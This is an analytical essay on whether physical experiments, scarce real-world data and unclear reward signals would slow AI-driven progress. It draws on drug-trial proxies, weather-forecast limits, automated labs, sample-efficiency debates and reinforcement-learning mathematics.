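Some proxies do work. Since the 1990s, American regulators have approved HIV drugs based on how much virus is in patients' blood after 24 or 48 weeks, without waiting to see who falls ill. The virus causes the disease, so a drug that lowers the amount of virus is less likely to leave patients worse off.

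Even a good proxy may not carry over to a new kind of treatment. Trials of statins, the most widely used cholesterol drugs, showed that lowering LDL cholesterol prevents heart attacks. Pfizer later tested torcetrapib, which worked by a different mechanism, in about 15,000 people. It lowered LDL cholesterol by a quarter and raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by 72%. But 93 people taking it died, compared with 59 in the control group. The drug also raised blood pressure, which is one likely reason for the extra deaths.

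AI-assisted medicine already relies on proxies of uncertain value. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors found a possible precursor of cancer in 54.8% of patients when software flagged growths during the colonoscopy, compared with 40.4% without it. The gain came mostly from growths under a centimetre, few of which would have become cancer soon. The trial didn't measure whether fewer people later got cancer or died of it.

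AI's best chance of shortening the wait is to find early indicators that people miss. In 2019, researchers at Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute trained a model to predict how long a lithium-ion battery would last from its first 100 charges, before most of the batteries had lost noticeable capacity. Its predictions were off by about 9% on average, for batteries that lasted between 150 and 2,300 charges. In a follow-up study, the team used these predictions to search for the best of 224 ways to charge a battery quickly. The search took 16 days. Testing every method until the batteries failed would have taken more than 500 days.

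That is a thirtyfold gain from an indicator that a machine found. But the team could train the model only because they had already run more than a hundred batteries until they wore out. Researchers have to compare any proxy with the slow outcome before they can trust it. Where old trials and medical records already contain the data for that comparison, an AI could find new proxies without any new waiting. The records are least helpful for treatments that work in a way nobody has tried, which are probably where an advanced AI would have most to offer.

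### Simulation and the limits that chaos sets

A simulation replaces waiting for an outcome with computing it. Engineers test circuits, bridges and aircraft wings on computers before building them, because they know the relevant physics and can solve the equations accurately enough. But nobody can simulate a living person well enough to predict what a new drug will do. Some of the relevant biology is unknown, and even if it were all known, tracking every molecule would take far too much compute.

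Narayanan told Ajeya Cotra that truly convincing simulations would count strongly against the idea that the outside world sets a speed limit on AI. A simulation by Waymo is partly convincing. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in each driver's place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The test required no new driving and put nobody at risk. But such a test can only include crashes that people have already had, so it can't reveal a mistake that only a driverless car would make.

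Some systems resist long-range simulation even when their laws are well known. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast starts at e₀ and doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it is

e(t) = e₀ · 2^(t/d)

The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some level *E*, which happens after

T = d · log₂(E / e₀)

Because of the logarithm, each extra day of useful forecast requires dividing the starting error by the same factor. Errors in large weather systems double in very roughly two days, so that factor is about 1.4, and ten extra days require dividing the error by 32. Reducing the error that much takes far better measurements as well as more compute. Halving the distance between the points in a weather model takes at least eight times as much arithmetic.

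The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that forecasting is even harder than this, because errors in small features such as individual clouds double within hours or less and then spread to larger ones. Measuring these small features better therefore adds less and less time to the forecast, and no improvement could extend detailed forecasts much past two or three weeks. So far, the useful range of forecasts has grown roughly with the logarithm of computing power, gaining about one day per decade over several decades in which computing power grew exponentially.

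AI has greatly improved weather forecasting without clearly breaking the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in December 2024, beat the leading conventional system on 97% of 1,320 measures of accuracy for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. It produces a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on a single chip, whereas the conventional system needs hours on a supercomputer. GenCast has extended the range of forecasts much less than it has reduced the compute they need.

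Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington challenged the two-week limit more directly in 2025. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind weather model, until its forecasts matched the actual weather. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

A real forecaster couldn't do this, because the adjustments depend on knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim also tried the adjusted starting conditions in a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, where the improvement peaked at 21%, at four days. Many of the adjustments therefore probably made up for flaws in GraphCast rather than errors in the measurements.

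Another reason for caution comes from a 2023 test of Pangu-Weather by Tobias Selz and George Craig of the University of Munich. They gave the model two almost identical starting points to see whether the forecasts would drift apart as they do in physics-based models. When the starting points differed very slightly, the gap between the forecasts lacked the fast early growth that Lorenz described. An AI model without this growth will make the weather look more predictable than it is. The exact limit of predictability is still unknown, but there is no good evidence yet that AI can forecast a particular day's weather a month ahead.

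Chaos is a weaker obstacle to technology than these results might suggest. Engineers rarely need to know what a chaotic system will do at a particular moment. The air flowing over a wing is turbulent, but the wing's average lift is predictable. Engineers can also often control a system they can't predict far ahead by measuring and correcting it frequently, just as a pilot can correct for each gust without forecasting later ones.

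### Automated laboratories

Even when a test has to be done physically, a company can eliminate the time samples spend waiting for people. Robots can move liquids at night, and an AI can start planning the next experiment as soon as the data arrive.

The design and analysis stages have sped up most. Biologists often want a binder, a small protein that binds tightly to a chosen target, because many drugs work this way. Designing one from scratch used to take months per target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, its models had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of H100 chip time, equal to about 260 chips running the whole time. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins.

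Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving Claude a contract laboratory's raw measurements and a two-sentence prompt. Claude returned finished analyses in 23 and 19 minutes, and its figure for the sample's purity, 96.4%, almost exactly matched the laboratory's. The post also notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is relatively fast.

The gain in the experiments themselves is harder to establish. Adaptyv, which tested some of the proteins, says its robots run the same experiments "many times faster and cheaper" than people with pipettes. A research group at North Carolina State University published a more specific figure in 2025. The group makes tiny semiconductor crystals by pumping chemicals through a thin tube. Its automated laboratory used to wait for each reaction to settle before measuring it. The laboratory now varies the conditions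 continuously and measures about twice a second, which yields at least ten times as much data in the same time.

Running more experiments in each round doesn't replace running more rounds, so ten times as much data doesn't mean ten times as many discoveries. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and had it look for a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. The laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions in only six rounds, and the cost fell by 40%. People working by hand could also have run six rounds, but with far fewer reactions in each.

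Automation can't speed up the biological and chemical processes being studied. Bacteria can double in 20 minutes, but human cells usually take about a day, and a mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks. Automated laboratories can therefore help most where the reaction is quick and the handling is slow, as in chemistry with fast reactions but not in a study of ageing in mice.

### Finding an enzyme system and finding out what it does

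A discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026 shows how much the speeds of search and experiment can differ. The company had Claude agents search a huge collection of DNA data for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists already use such enzymes as tools, so new kinds may be valuable.

Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes a search in which roughly 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on the 20 that looked most interesting. The search used little compute by the standards of 2026. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, puts the total at about 210 million tokens, around a six-hundredth of what OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents produced.

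In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that a Claude agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria, next to the gene for an enzyme. The pattern resembled part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Conventional software sorts sequences by features its programmers chose in advance, so it can overlook anything they didn't think of. Claude spotted the repeats by reading the DNA directly, as a human expert might, but it read more DNA than any human expert could.

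Next, Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that when one of these viruses infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the repeats give rise to a set of distinct short RNA molecules. The repeats therefore do something, but their function was unknown when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) came out on 23 September, and it was still unknown in mid-October. To identify it, biologists will have to work out what the RNA molecules attach to, what the neighbouring gene does, and what happens to the virus without them. Nothing so far suggests that the system can edit genes. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told reporters that most of the work lies in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

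It is also unclear how much of the discovery was made in the 21 hours. Mario Rodríguez Mestre says that unpublished work from his time as a doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen describes the same patterns. He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quotes him as calling it "essentially the same finding". Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the company implied. Anthropic says that its scientists gave only high-level direction. The Irish Times reports in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that the company also denies training Claude on users' conversations and says its biology team can't see them.

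Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Mestre's research is unpublished. If Mestre is right about the human guidance, the 21-hour figure doesn't account for some of the expertise that made the search succeed. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and says these systems are very good at "grunt work" when experts direct them. Either way, the agents did the reading far faster than people could have.

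The history of CRISPR suggests how long the remaining work could take, and how much of that time AI might save. Japanese researchers noticed CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but biologists didn't prove what they were for until 2007. Experiments took up little of that time. For many years few people were interested in the repeats, and there was too little viral DNA on record for comparison. In 2005 three groups noticed that the sequences between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested that bacteria use them to recognise attackers. A team at the food company Danisco then confirmed this by exposing bacteria to viruses and checking the survivors' DNA. With the right data, AI agents could probably have made the 2005 connection in an afternoon, but somebody would still have had to grow the bacteria to confirm it.

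## Whether AI can learn real-world work without long practice

Surgeons, salespeople and site managers learn much of their work by doing it. AI learned to program partly because programmers had put billions of lines of code online, but few people leave such a record of running a building site. AI might master most work within a year or so if it can learn a job from a little experience, as people do. If it needs long practice in every new job, it will spread through the economy slowly even after it has automated its own research.

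### The case that skill needs practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, doubts that AI could master most work from inside a data centre. He observes that models have become good at what they had a chance to practise. Much of that practice happens in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a grader. Mechanize, a company that builds them, says an engineer spends a week on each one to fix a single weakness in a leading model. If practice in one skill carried over widely to others, Reed would expect AI companies to have shown this by now.

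For most jobs, models have no record of the work itself to practise on. They learn from descriptions, commentary and advice, which Reed compares to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Programming is an exception because the code is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours to bring AI coding to its present level, and thinks most other jobs are still in that position.

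Reed argues that even a learner a thousand times more efficient gains nothing where no relevant data exist. This is a response to the common objection that better algorithms will need less data. Simulations can't replace the missing data, because nobody can tell whether a simulated negotiation is realistic without data on real ones.

Some information doesn't exist until somebody acts. Customers may not know what they would pay for a product they have never seen, and their choice depends on what competitors offer that week. The economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central planning. They argued that people reveal what they know and want by trading, so no planning office can collect that information beforehand. Reed thinks an AI in a data centre would face the same problem, however intelligent it was.

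This argument shows that AI would need some real-world experience, but not how much. A graduate who has only read about negotiation also lacks practical experience, yet may become competent after a few dozen attempts. Entrepreneurs can't know in advance what customers want, so they launch a product and find out. How much experience AI would need depends on its sample efficiency, meaning how little data it needs to reach a given level of skill.

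### How much data AI needs compared with people

By a simple count, people learn from far less data than AI. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel says self-driving systems have needed at least a thousand times more data than a teenager, even if the teenager's whole life counts as practice. That seems too high for Waymo's driverless miles alone, which at 25 miles an hour come to about a hundred times a 16-year-old's waking life.

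Patel considers reasons why comparing children with AI models might be unfair. Evolution could have done most of a child's training in advance, but the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while leading models take up terabytes, so evolution more likely supplied the rules for learning than the knowledge. Children also see, hear and touch things, which adds far more data than words do. But people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, so this extra data probably doesn't explain why people learn so quickly.

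The brain is also much larger than current models, with about 100 trillion connections, and larger models need less data. The formula behind DeepMind's 2022 rule for balancing size and data shows how much this could help:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *L* is pretraining loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E*, *A* and *B* are constants, and DeepMind estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. If a company splits its compute optimally between size and data, the size term, A/N^α, equals β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. The data could therefore shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must learn differently, since making current models larger could not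 close the gap.

The saving could be greater for real models, because companies train small models on more text than this rule recommends to make them cheap to run. With 100 times the recommended tokens per parameter, the same calculation gives a saving of about 200-fold, still far short of 50,000.

Prior knowledge explains another part of the gap. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, redrew a simple video game to make its ladders, keys and monsters unrecognisable. People finished the original in under two minutes but took more than 20 to finish the disguised version. AI can also learn quickly in the right conditions. A trained language model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example. In 2024 a program called EfficientZero V2 beat the human benchmark on average across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It learned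 a model of each game and practised inside that model, but it still did badly at some games with rare rewards.

Even a model that has read much of the internet needs a lot of help with each new skill. Patel points out that AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and scoring guides, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

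Companies can often afford to train AI inefficiently because they can spread the cost over many uses. Training a model on millions of bookkeeping tasks makes sense if it then does the books for millions of firms, though it would be absurd to train a single human bookkeeper that way. The need for long practice is therefore less of an obstacle in common, predictable jobs than in jobs that few people do or where every case is different.

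### Better data without more experience

Reed also doubts that algorithms have become much more sample-efficient, because better data seem to explain most of the recent progress. In Patel and Han's experiment with small models, newer data helped more than newer methods, which supports this view.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) draws a different conclusion from the result, arguing that the data improved mainly through better filtering and through synthetic data, which models generate to train other models. The 2019 dataset, for example, contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, researchers were training a separate model to predict which pages would be most useful. Machine-learning researchers did this work without being experts in law or medicine, so AI that is good at machine learning could do it too.

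The experiment is good evidence that companies can get more out of existing text. However, it didn't test synthetic data, and most of its datasets were different selections from the same copy of the web. It also tested the models mostly on multiple-choice questions rather than on doing a job. Filtering can't produce a record of somebody closing a sale, even if it finds the best advice on how to do it.

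### Inventing a better learner first

Tom Davidson agrees that automating the economy with today's algorithms would take a huge amount of data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes his alternative, in which companies automate AI research before most other work. They can study that job closely because their own staff do it. The automated researchers would then invent a way of learning that needs far less data, and companies would collect data on other jobs only after that.

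This plan depends on the difference between a trained model and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm learned both games, starting from scratch each time. Researchers invented the transformer to process language and now also use it for images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved among hunter-gatherers, and people now use it to study string theory. Davidson therefore expects a learning algorithm developed on digital tasks to work for other jobs too, even if no model trained on the digital tasks could do those jobs.

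These examples show that learning algorithms can transfer widely, but none fully supports Davidson's argument. AlphaZero worked for different games, but they all had fixed rules and a clear winner, and it played about 44 million games against itself to learn chess. The transformer spread to fields that already had plenty of data. Human learning is efficient in very different fields, but evolution selected it in the physical world, among other people. It shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not that anyone could find it using digital tasks alone.

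Davidson suggests several ways to find a more efficient way for AI to learn. Companies could improve training from scratch, though Davidson is unsure that this will ever match human efficiency. They could also build on in-context learning, in which a model adapts to what it reads during a task without changing its parameters. Davidson thinks this would probably require models to keep notes in an internal code instead of words.

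### Slowdowns on the way to a better learner

Davidson accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from, but few records of how good researchers choose their experiments.

Once AI does the research, its own discoveries could make it worse at the job for a while. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. A method an AI invented last week would have no such literature. The AI could write thousands of worked examples for its successors, but this would take compute, and models often learn less from synthetic examples than from human ones.

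Data quality would also become harder to improve. Companies can now hire experts to produce better training examples than the average web page provides. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Once AI is better than any expert, it would have to produce better examples itself, for instance by thinking for much longer than usual.

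Davidson argues that data problems would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If both steps took 50% longer, the first would take six months and the second 1.5 months, so the second would still take a quarter as long as the first. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the whole intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

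This conclusion requires the handicap to be about the same at every step. If each step would otherwise take three-quarters as long as the one before, a handicap that grew by a third each time would cancel the acceleration. The handicap might grow if superhuman work became harder to check as it got better. It might also shrink, because a more efficient learner needs fewer examples of each new method, but nobody has measured either effect.

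### Choosing a learner with digital tasks

Reed's most direct objection to this plan is that researchers can't judge a learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems for it to learn from. Davidson proposes developing the algorithm on some digital tasks and then testing it on very different ones. An algorithm developed on mathematics and code, for example, might have to learn World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and badly designed government IT systems. Researchers would also try it on a few real-world tasks, and repeat the process until they found an algorithm that transferred well.

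Most digital tasks give quick feedback, can be restarted after a mistake and have a definite score, but real work often lacks these features. Researchers could make the tasks more realistic by delaying the score, adding random errors and allowing only one attempt. However, they could not reproduce the reactions of real customers or colleagues without already knowing how those people would react, so an algorithm might do well on everything the researchers thought to simulate and still fail at work.

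Some real tests are therefore necessary, but choosing a learning algorithm takes far fewer of them than teaching every skill would. Suppose researchers try *k* algorithms on *n* jobs drawn at random from the whole economy, and score each attempt between 0 and 1. A standard result in statistics guarantees, with 95% confidence, that every algorithm's average score is within ε of its true average if

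n ≥ ln(40k) / (2ε²)

If digital tests have left ten candidate algorithms and an error of 0.1 is acceptable, about 300 jobs are enough. For 1,000 algorithms, the number rises only to about 530. That is more than the "few" tasks Davidson mentions, but far less than the deployment throughout the economy that Reed thinks necessary.

The calculation assumes that the jobs are a fair sample and that researchers don't adjust the algorithms to suit them. Testing ten algorithms on 300 jobs takes 3,000 trials, which could all run at once if enough employers agreed. But each trial lasts as long as the job takes to learn, so if that were a month, each round of improvement that needed a real test would add at least a month.

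### Three hundred years of experience in four months

With an efficient learner, companies could collect the data for each job quickly, at least if everyone cooperated. Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months:

1,000 people × 4/12 of a year ≈ 333 years of experience

If those people work 2,000 hours a year and encounter 2,000 words an hour, the recordings contain about 1.3 billion words, in addition to the video. Leading models pretrain on roughly 10,000 times as many words or more, so the recordings would add little for a model that learns the way current ones do. They would be plenty for a model that learned as efficiently as a person, since few people need more than ten years to become good at a job.

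The cost looks manageable. The American government's standard classification has 867 occupations. Paying 1,000 people in each for four months, at $100,000 a year, would cost about $29 billion, roughly 3% of the world's spending on AI equipment and data centres in 2026. But many of these occupations include very different jobs, and splitting them into 10,000 narrower ones would raise the cost to about $330 billion and require ten million people.

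Each recording also covers only four months, so three centuries of experience can still leave out the long-term results of decisions. A recording might show a manager hiring someone, but not how the new employee was doing two years later. For decisions like this, companies would have to keep recording or find old records that show the outcome. Unusual events cause less trouble. Something that happens to a worker once in a 40-year career would appear about eight times, though an emergency that happens once in 1,000 years of work would have only a 28% chance of appearing.

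Reed expects collection to take much longer than four months. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news article on the dispute, Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, describing the work aloud and helping the AI when it gets stuck. Even then, Reed thinks companies would need months of recordings to begin, their first attempt would fail, and they would need more time to learn to use this new kind of data. Such small delays could add several years.

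People who build training tasks already run into a shortage of experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes reinforcement learning environments for several leading AI companies. McIntyre told Transformer that the work depends heavily on human expertise, that computer security has only so many top specialists to hire, and that companies that go too fast will "just produce slop". This is good evidence about the methods of 2026, but it applies less to the learner Davidson has in mind, which by assumption could learn from messy recordings as an apprentice learns from watching.

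### Firms that won't share their data

Davidson is less sure that firms would hand over their data. A firm's records and working methods often give it an advantage, and its competitors could end up using an AI trained on them. Companies that sell AI to businesses therefore promise not to train on their customers' data.

Davidson answers that an AI company could pay more than the data are worth to the firm, perhaps in its own shares, because a trained AI would be useful across the whole economy. Forethought also gives a hypothetical example in which this fails. Three sandwich firms each make $1 a year, and an AI company wants data from all of them.

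| Firms that sell their data | Profit of the whole industry | Profit of each seller | Profit of a firm that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | – | $1 |
| Two | $5 | $0.50 | $4 |
| All three | $9 | $3 | – |

All three firms would gain by selling together. But if two sell, the third has the only data still missing and can demand most of the profit, so each firm would rather be the one that refuses. Two firms that sell without the third end up worse off than before. A contract that took effect only if all three signed would solve this, because a firm that refused would go back to making $1. Competition authorities might object to this deal between rivals.

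An AI company could instead train a separate copy on each firm's data and let only that firm use it. This protects the firm's advantage, but each copy learns from less data than if the firms had pooled theirs. Employees may also refuse to help train their replacements, and privacy law may cause delays in fields such as medicine. Davidson expects competition to overcome most of this resistance, because once one firm has a much cheaper AI workforce, its rivals will soon have to follow. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the software explosion. Schools, courts and public hospitals face much less competitive pressure.

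### Inferring much from few observations

A strong enough reasoner might need far less than 300 years of recordings. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument for this in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, people are much cleverer than they are now, and stars begin to flicker in a code that carries a single picture from another universe. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and by the third, physicists have worked out much of how objects move in that universe. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

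The story also states the theoretical limit on such inference. On average, each extra bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. If a theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, a reasoner that prefers short theories might initially give it a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. It would then need at least 1,000 bits of evidence to find the theory likely. A single photograph contains millions of bits, so this limit alone does not rule out Yudkowsky's claim.

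But most of those bits have no bearing on gravity. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update on evidence, shows why this is a problem:

new odds of A against B = old odds × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

If theories A and B predict the same frames equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds never change, however many frames the reasoner sees. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal made this objection in a reply to Yudkowsky. A video of a falling apple fits Newton's law of gravity, but it also fits a rule that the ground pulls on everything equally, or a camera inside an accelerating spaceship. A video of two apples even seems to count against Newton, because they fall side by side without visibly attracting each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds under their mutual gravity, and a light breeze pushes them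 billions of times harder.

Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus in 1798 to detect the gravitational attraction between lead balls, using balls of about 160 kilograms and a sealed enclosure to keep out draughts. Physicists needed precise records of Mercury's orbit and photographs of stars near the sun during an eclipse to test Einstein's theory of gravity against Newton's. Titotal accepts that an AI could work out the laws of physics from the same experiments much faster than people did, but argues that it would still need the experiments.

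Both arguments can be right, because Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration. A strong reasoner could list the plausible theories after very few observations and then choose the experiment for which the theories' predictions differ most.

Current AI falls well short of learning real-world work without long practice. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. 张 reports that it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a language model only on text from before 1900 and described the photoelectric effect to it. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation, but it mostly imitated the physics writing of the time. Neither result is much evidence about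 the strongest models, which are far larger and learn from far more text.

Leading models have done better when they can run experiments. In *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), ARIA, a British government research agency, describes a test in which an AI system had to discover the hidden laws of five simulated worlds by trial and error. The laws were unlike Earth's, so the system could not recall the answers from its training data. Success rates had risen sharply with the models of the previous six months, though unevenly across subjects.

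Some researchers doubt that more data or experiments would be enough. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy of Google DeepMind points out that Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by generalising from it, so the hard part was thinking of the hypothesis. Zahavy argues that language models are structurally incapable of this step. That claim now looks too strong. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance, although it combined ideas already in the literature.

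Physics is also an unusually favourable case, because a few short laws explain a vast number of observations. Much everyday work depends on facts that no short law implies, such as which supplier tends to deliver late. If a million customers each decide independently whether to buy a new product, the only way to learn every answer is to ask every customer. A company rarely needs every answer, though, and a random sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate the share who would buy it to within about three percentage points. But people often say they would buy something and then don't, so the company may have to put the product on sale to find out.

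## How unclear rewards slow learning

Current AI models learn some of their most valuable skills from scores. A company can score a product by counting how many people buy it, but many kinds of work produce no such number, which slows AI down.

### From a score to a change in the model

One widely used form of reinforcement learning is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break each round of it into four steps. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a grader gives each answer a reward, *r*. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the group:

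A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Finally, it changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction

Σ A · ∇ log P(answer | question)

Here ∇ log P is the adjustment that would make an answer more likely, so answers with a positive *A* become more likely and those with a negative *A* become less likely.

Suppose two of eight answers pass and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is +1.73 for each answer that passed and −0.58 for each that failed. Nobody shows the model a correct solution or explains why the other six failed. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

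A reinforcement learning run with 1,000 updates, each using 128 questions and 16 attempts per question, produces about two million attempts to grade. Grading them by hand at five minutes each would take one person 85 working years. A program that takes one second per answer could do it in about half an hour on 1,000 processors. Helen Toner points out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that with automatic grading, the main limit on how long a company can train a model is its compute. This is the great advantage of verifiable rewards, which AI companies have used most in mathematics and programming.

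### At most one bit per attempt

Even a perfectly accurate pass or fail carries little information. If a model passes with probability *p*, the average information in one result is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is one bit, when the model passes half the time. If it passes only 1% of the time, a result carries about 0.08 bits, because it is nearly always the failure that anyone would have predicted.

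Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Ord estimates that each token of pretraining text carries about 3 bits of information that the model could not have predicted. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens to get one bit, or more than a million on a long agent task. That is roughly 30,000 to 3 million times less information per token.

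Learning slows most on hard tasks. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of 16 attempts contains no success 85% of the time. In Rad and colleagues' simplified model of GRPO, the pass rate rises about 130 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%. An AI model that never succeeds doesn't start learning at all. A company can often avoid this by choosing questions that the model gets right about half the time, or by giving partial credit, such as a point for each test a program passes.

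Ord's figures are upper limits, and Ord accepts that they may exaggerate the problem because some bits are worth much more than others. Knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, whereas some of what a model learns in pretraining is the exact wording of hasty comments on discussion boards. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained a small model on the same 2,000 questions, either to copy correct answers or by reinforcement learning. At the same accuracy, the model stored about 193 bits of detail specific to those questions when it learned by copying and about 57 when it learned by reinforcement. The reinforcement learning run graded 48,000 answers, which could have carried up to 48,000 bits, so the limit of one bit per answer did not hold it back.

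It is unclear how much the low information content slows learning at the scale of a leading model. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's results that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute on each answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Even if the estimate is right, low information content wouldn't fully explain such poor returns. If each token carried a fixed fraction of the information it carries in pretraining, reinforcement learning would need more compute to reach any given level of performance, but each tenfold increase would still help just as much.

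### Which action earned the reward

GRPO raises or lowers the probability of an entire attempt, so every action in it gets the same credit or blame. As *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes, this makes an agent more likely to repeat useless actions from successful attempts and less likely to repeat useful actions from failed ones. Working out which actions deserve the reward is called credit assignment.

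These errors average out over enough attempts, because useful actions turn up more often in successes. But longer tasks need more attempts. Suppose the score is the sum of *n* independent contributions with equal variance, one from each action. When measuring the effect of one action, the others add noise. The total variance is *n* times that of a single action, so the measurement takes about *n* times as many attempts as it would if the action had its own score. An agent that takes 1,000 actions would need about 1,000 times as many attempts.

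Scoring each action would solve the problem if anyone knew the right scores. *GraphHCA* (2026) estimates them from the ratio

P(success | situation after the action) / P(success | situation before it)

If attempts succeed 20% of the time from the situation before an action and 40% of the time from the situation after it, the action doubled the chance of success and deserves credit. But estimating these chances takes several attempts from the same or very similar situations. An agent in a computer game can return to the same room many times, while a negotiator rarely gets the same offer from the same person twice.

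Scoring each action can make training unstable. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) found that this happened when an agent had tried an action only rarely and got lucky. Giving less weight to evidence from rarely tried actions raised success rates by 5.2 percentage points on simulated household tasks and 7.3 points on simulated online shopping. These tasks are short compared with real work. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that researchers have tested them on attempts of only 5 to 30 turns, and that credit assignment is largely unsolved when the final score is uncertain.

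The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suspected in 2025 that companies were mostly avoiding the problem. His Interconnects article *What comes next with reinforcement learning* discusses Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that writes reports from web searches. He thought reinforcement learning made the model reliable at the individual parts of the job, while prompting and a longer running time put the parts together. This approach can work well when people know how to divide up the job.

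Lambert also notes that many researchers once expected models to need a score for each step of their reasoning in mathematics and code, but rewarding only the final result worked better. This might also be true for longer tasks, although the number of attempts needed is a bigger problem when each one takes days.

### Graders that make random mistakes

So far the score has been correct. Real graders make two kinds of mistake, rejecting good answers and accepting bad ones. A simple measure of a grader's accuracy is

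J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

A perfect grader has a *J* of 1, and one that flips a coin has a *J* of 0. A grader that passes 60% of good answers and 40% of bad ones has a *J* of 0.2.

Suppose one way of working gives a good answer 60% of the time and another 50%. A perfect grader's results will differ by 10 percentage points on average, but with a *J* of 0.2 the gap is only 2 points. The random variation in the results doesn't shrink with the gap. Since averaging reduces this variation only with the square root of the number of attempts,

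attempts needed ∝ 1 / J²

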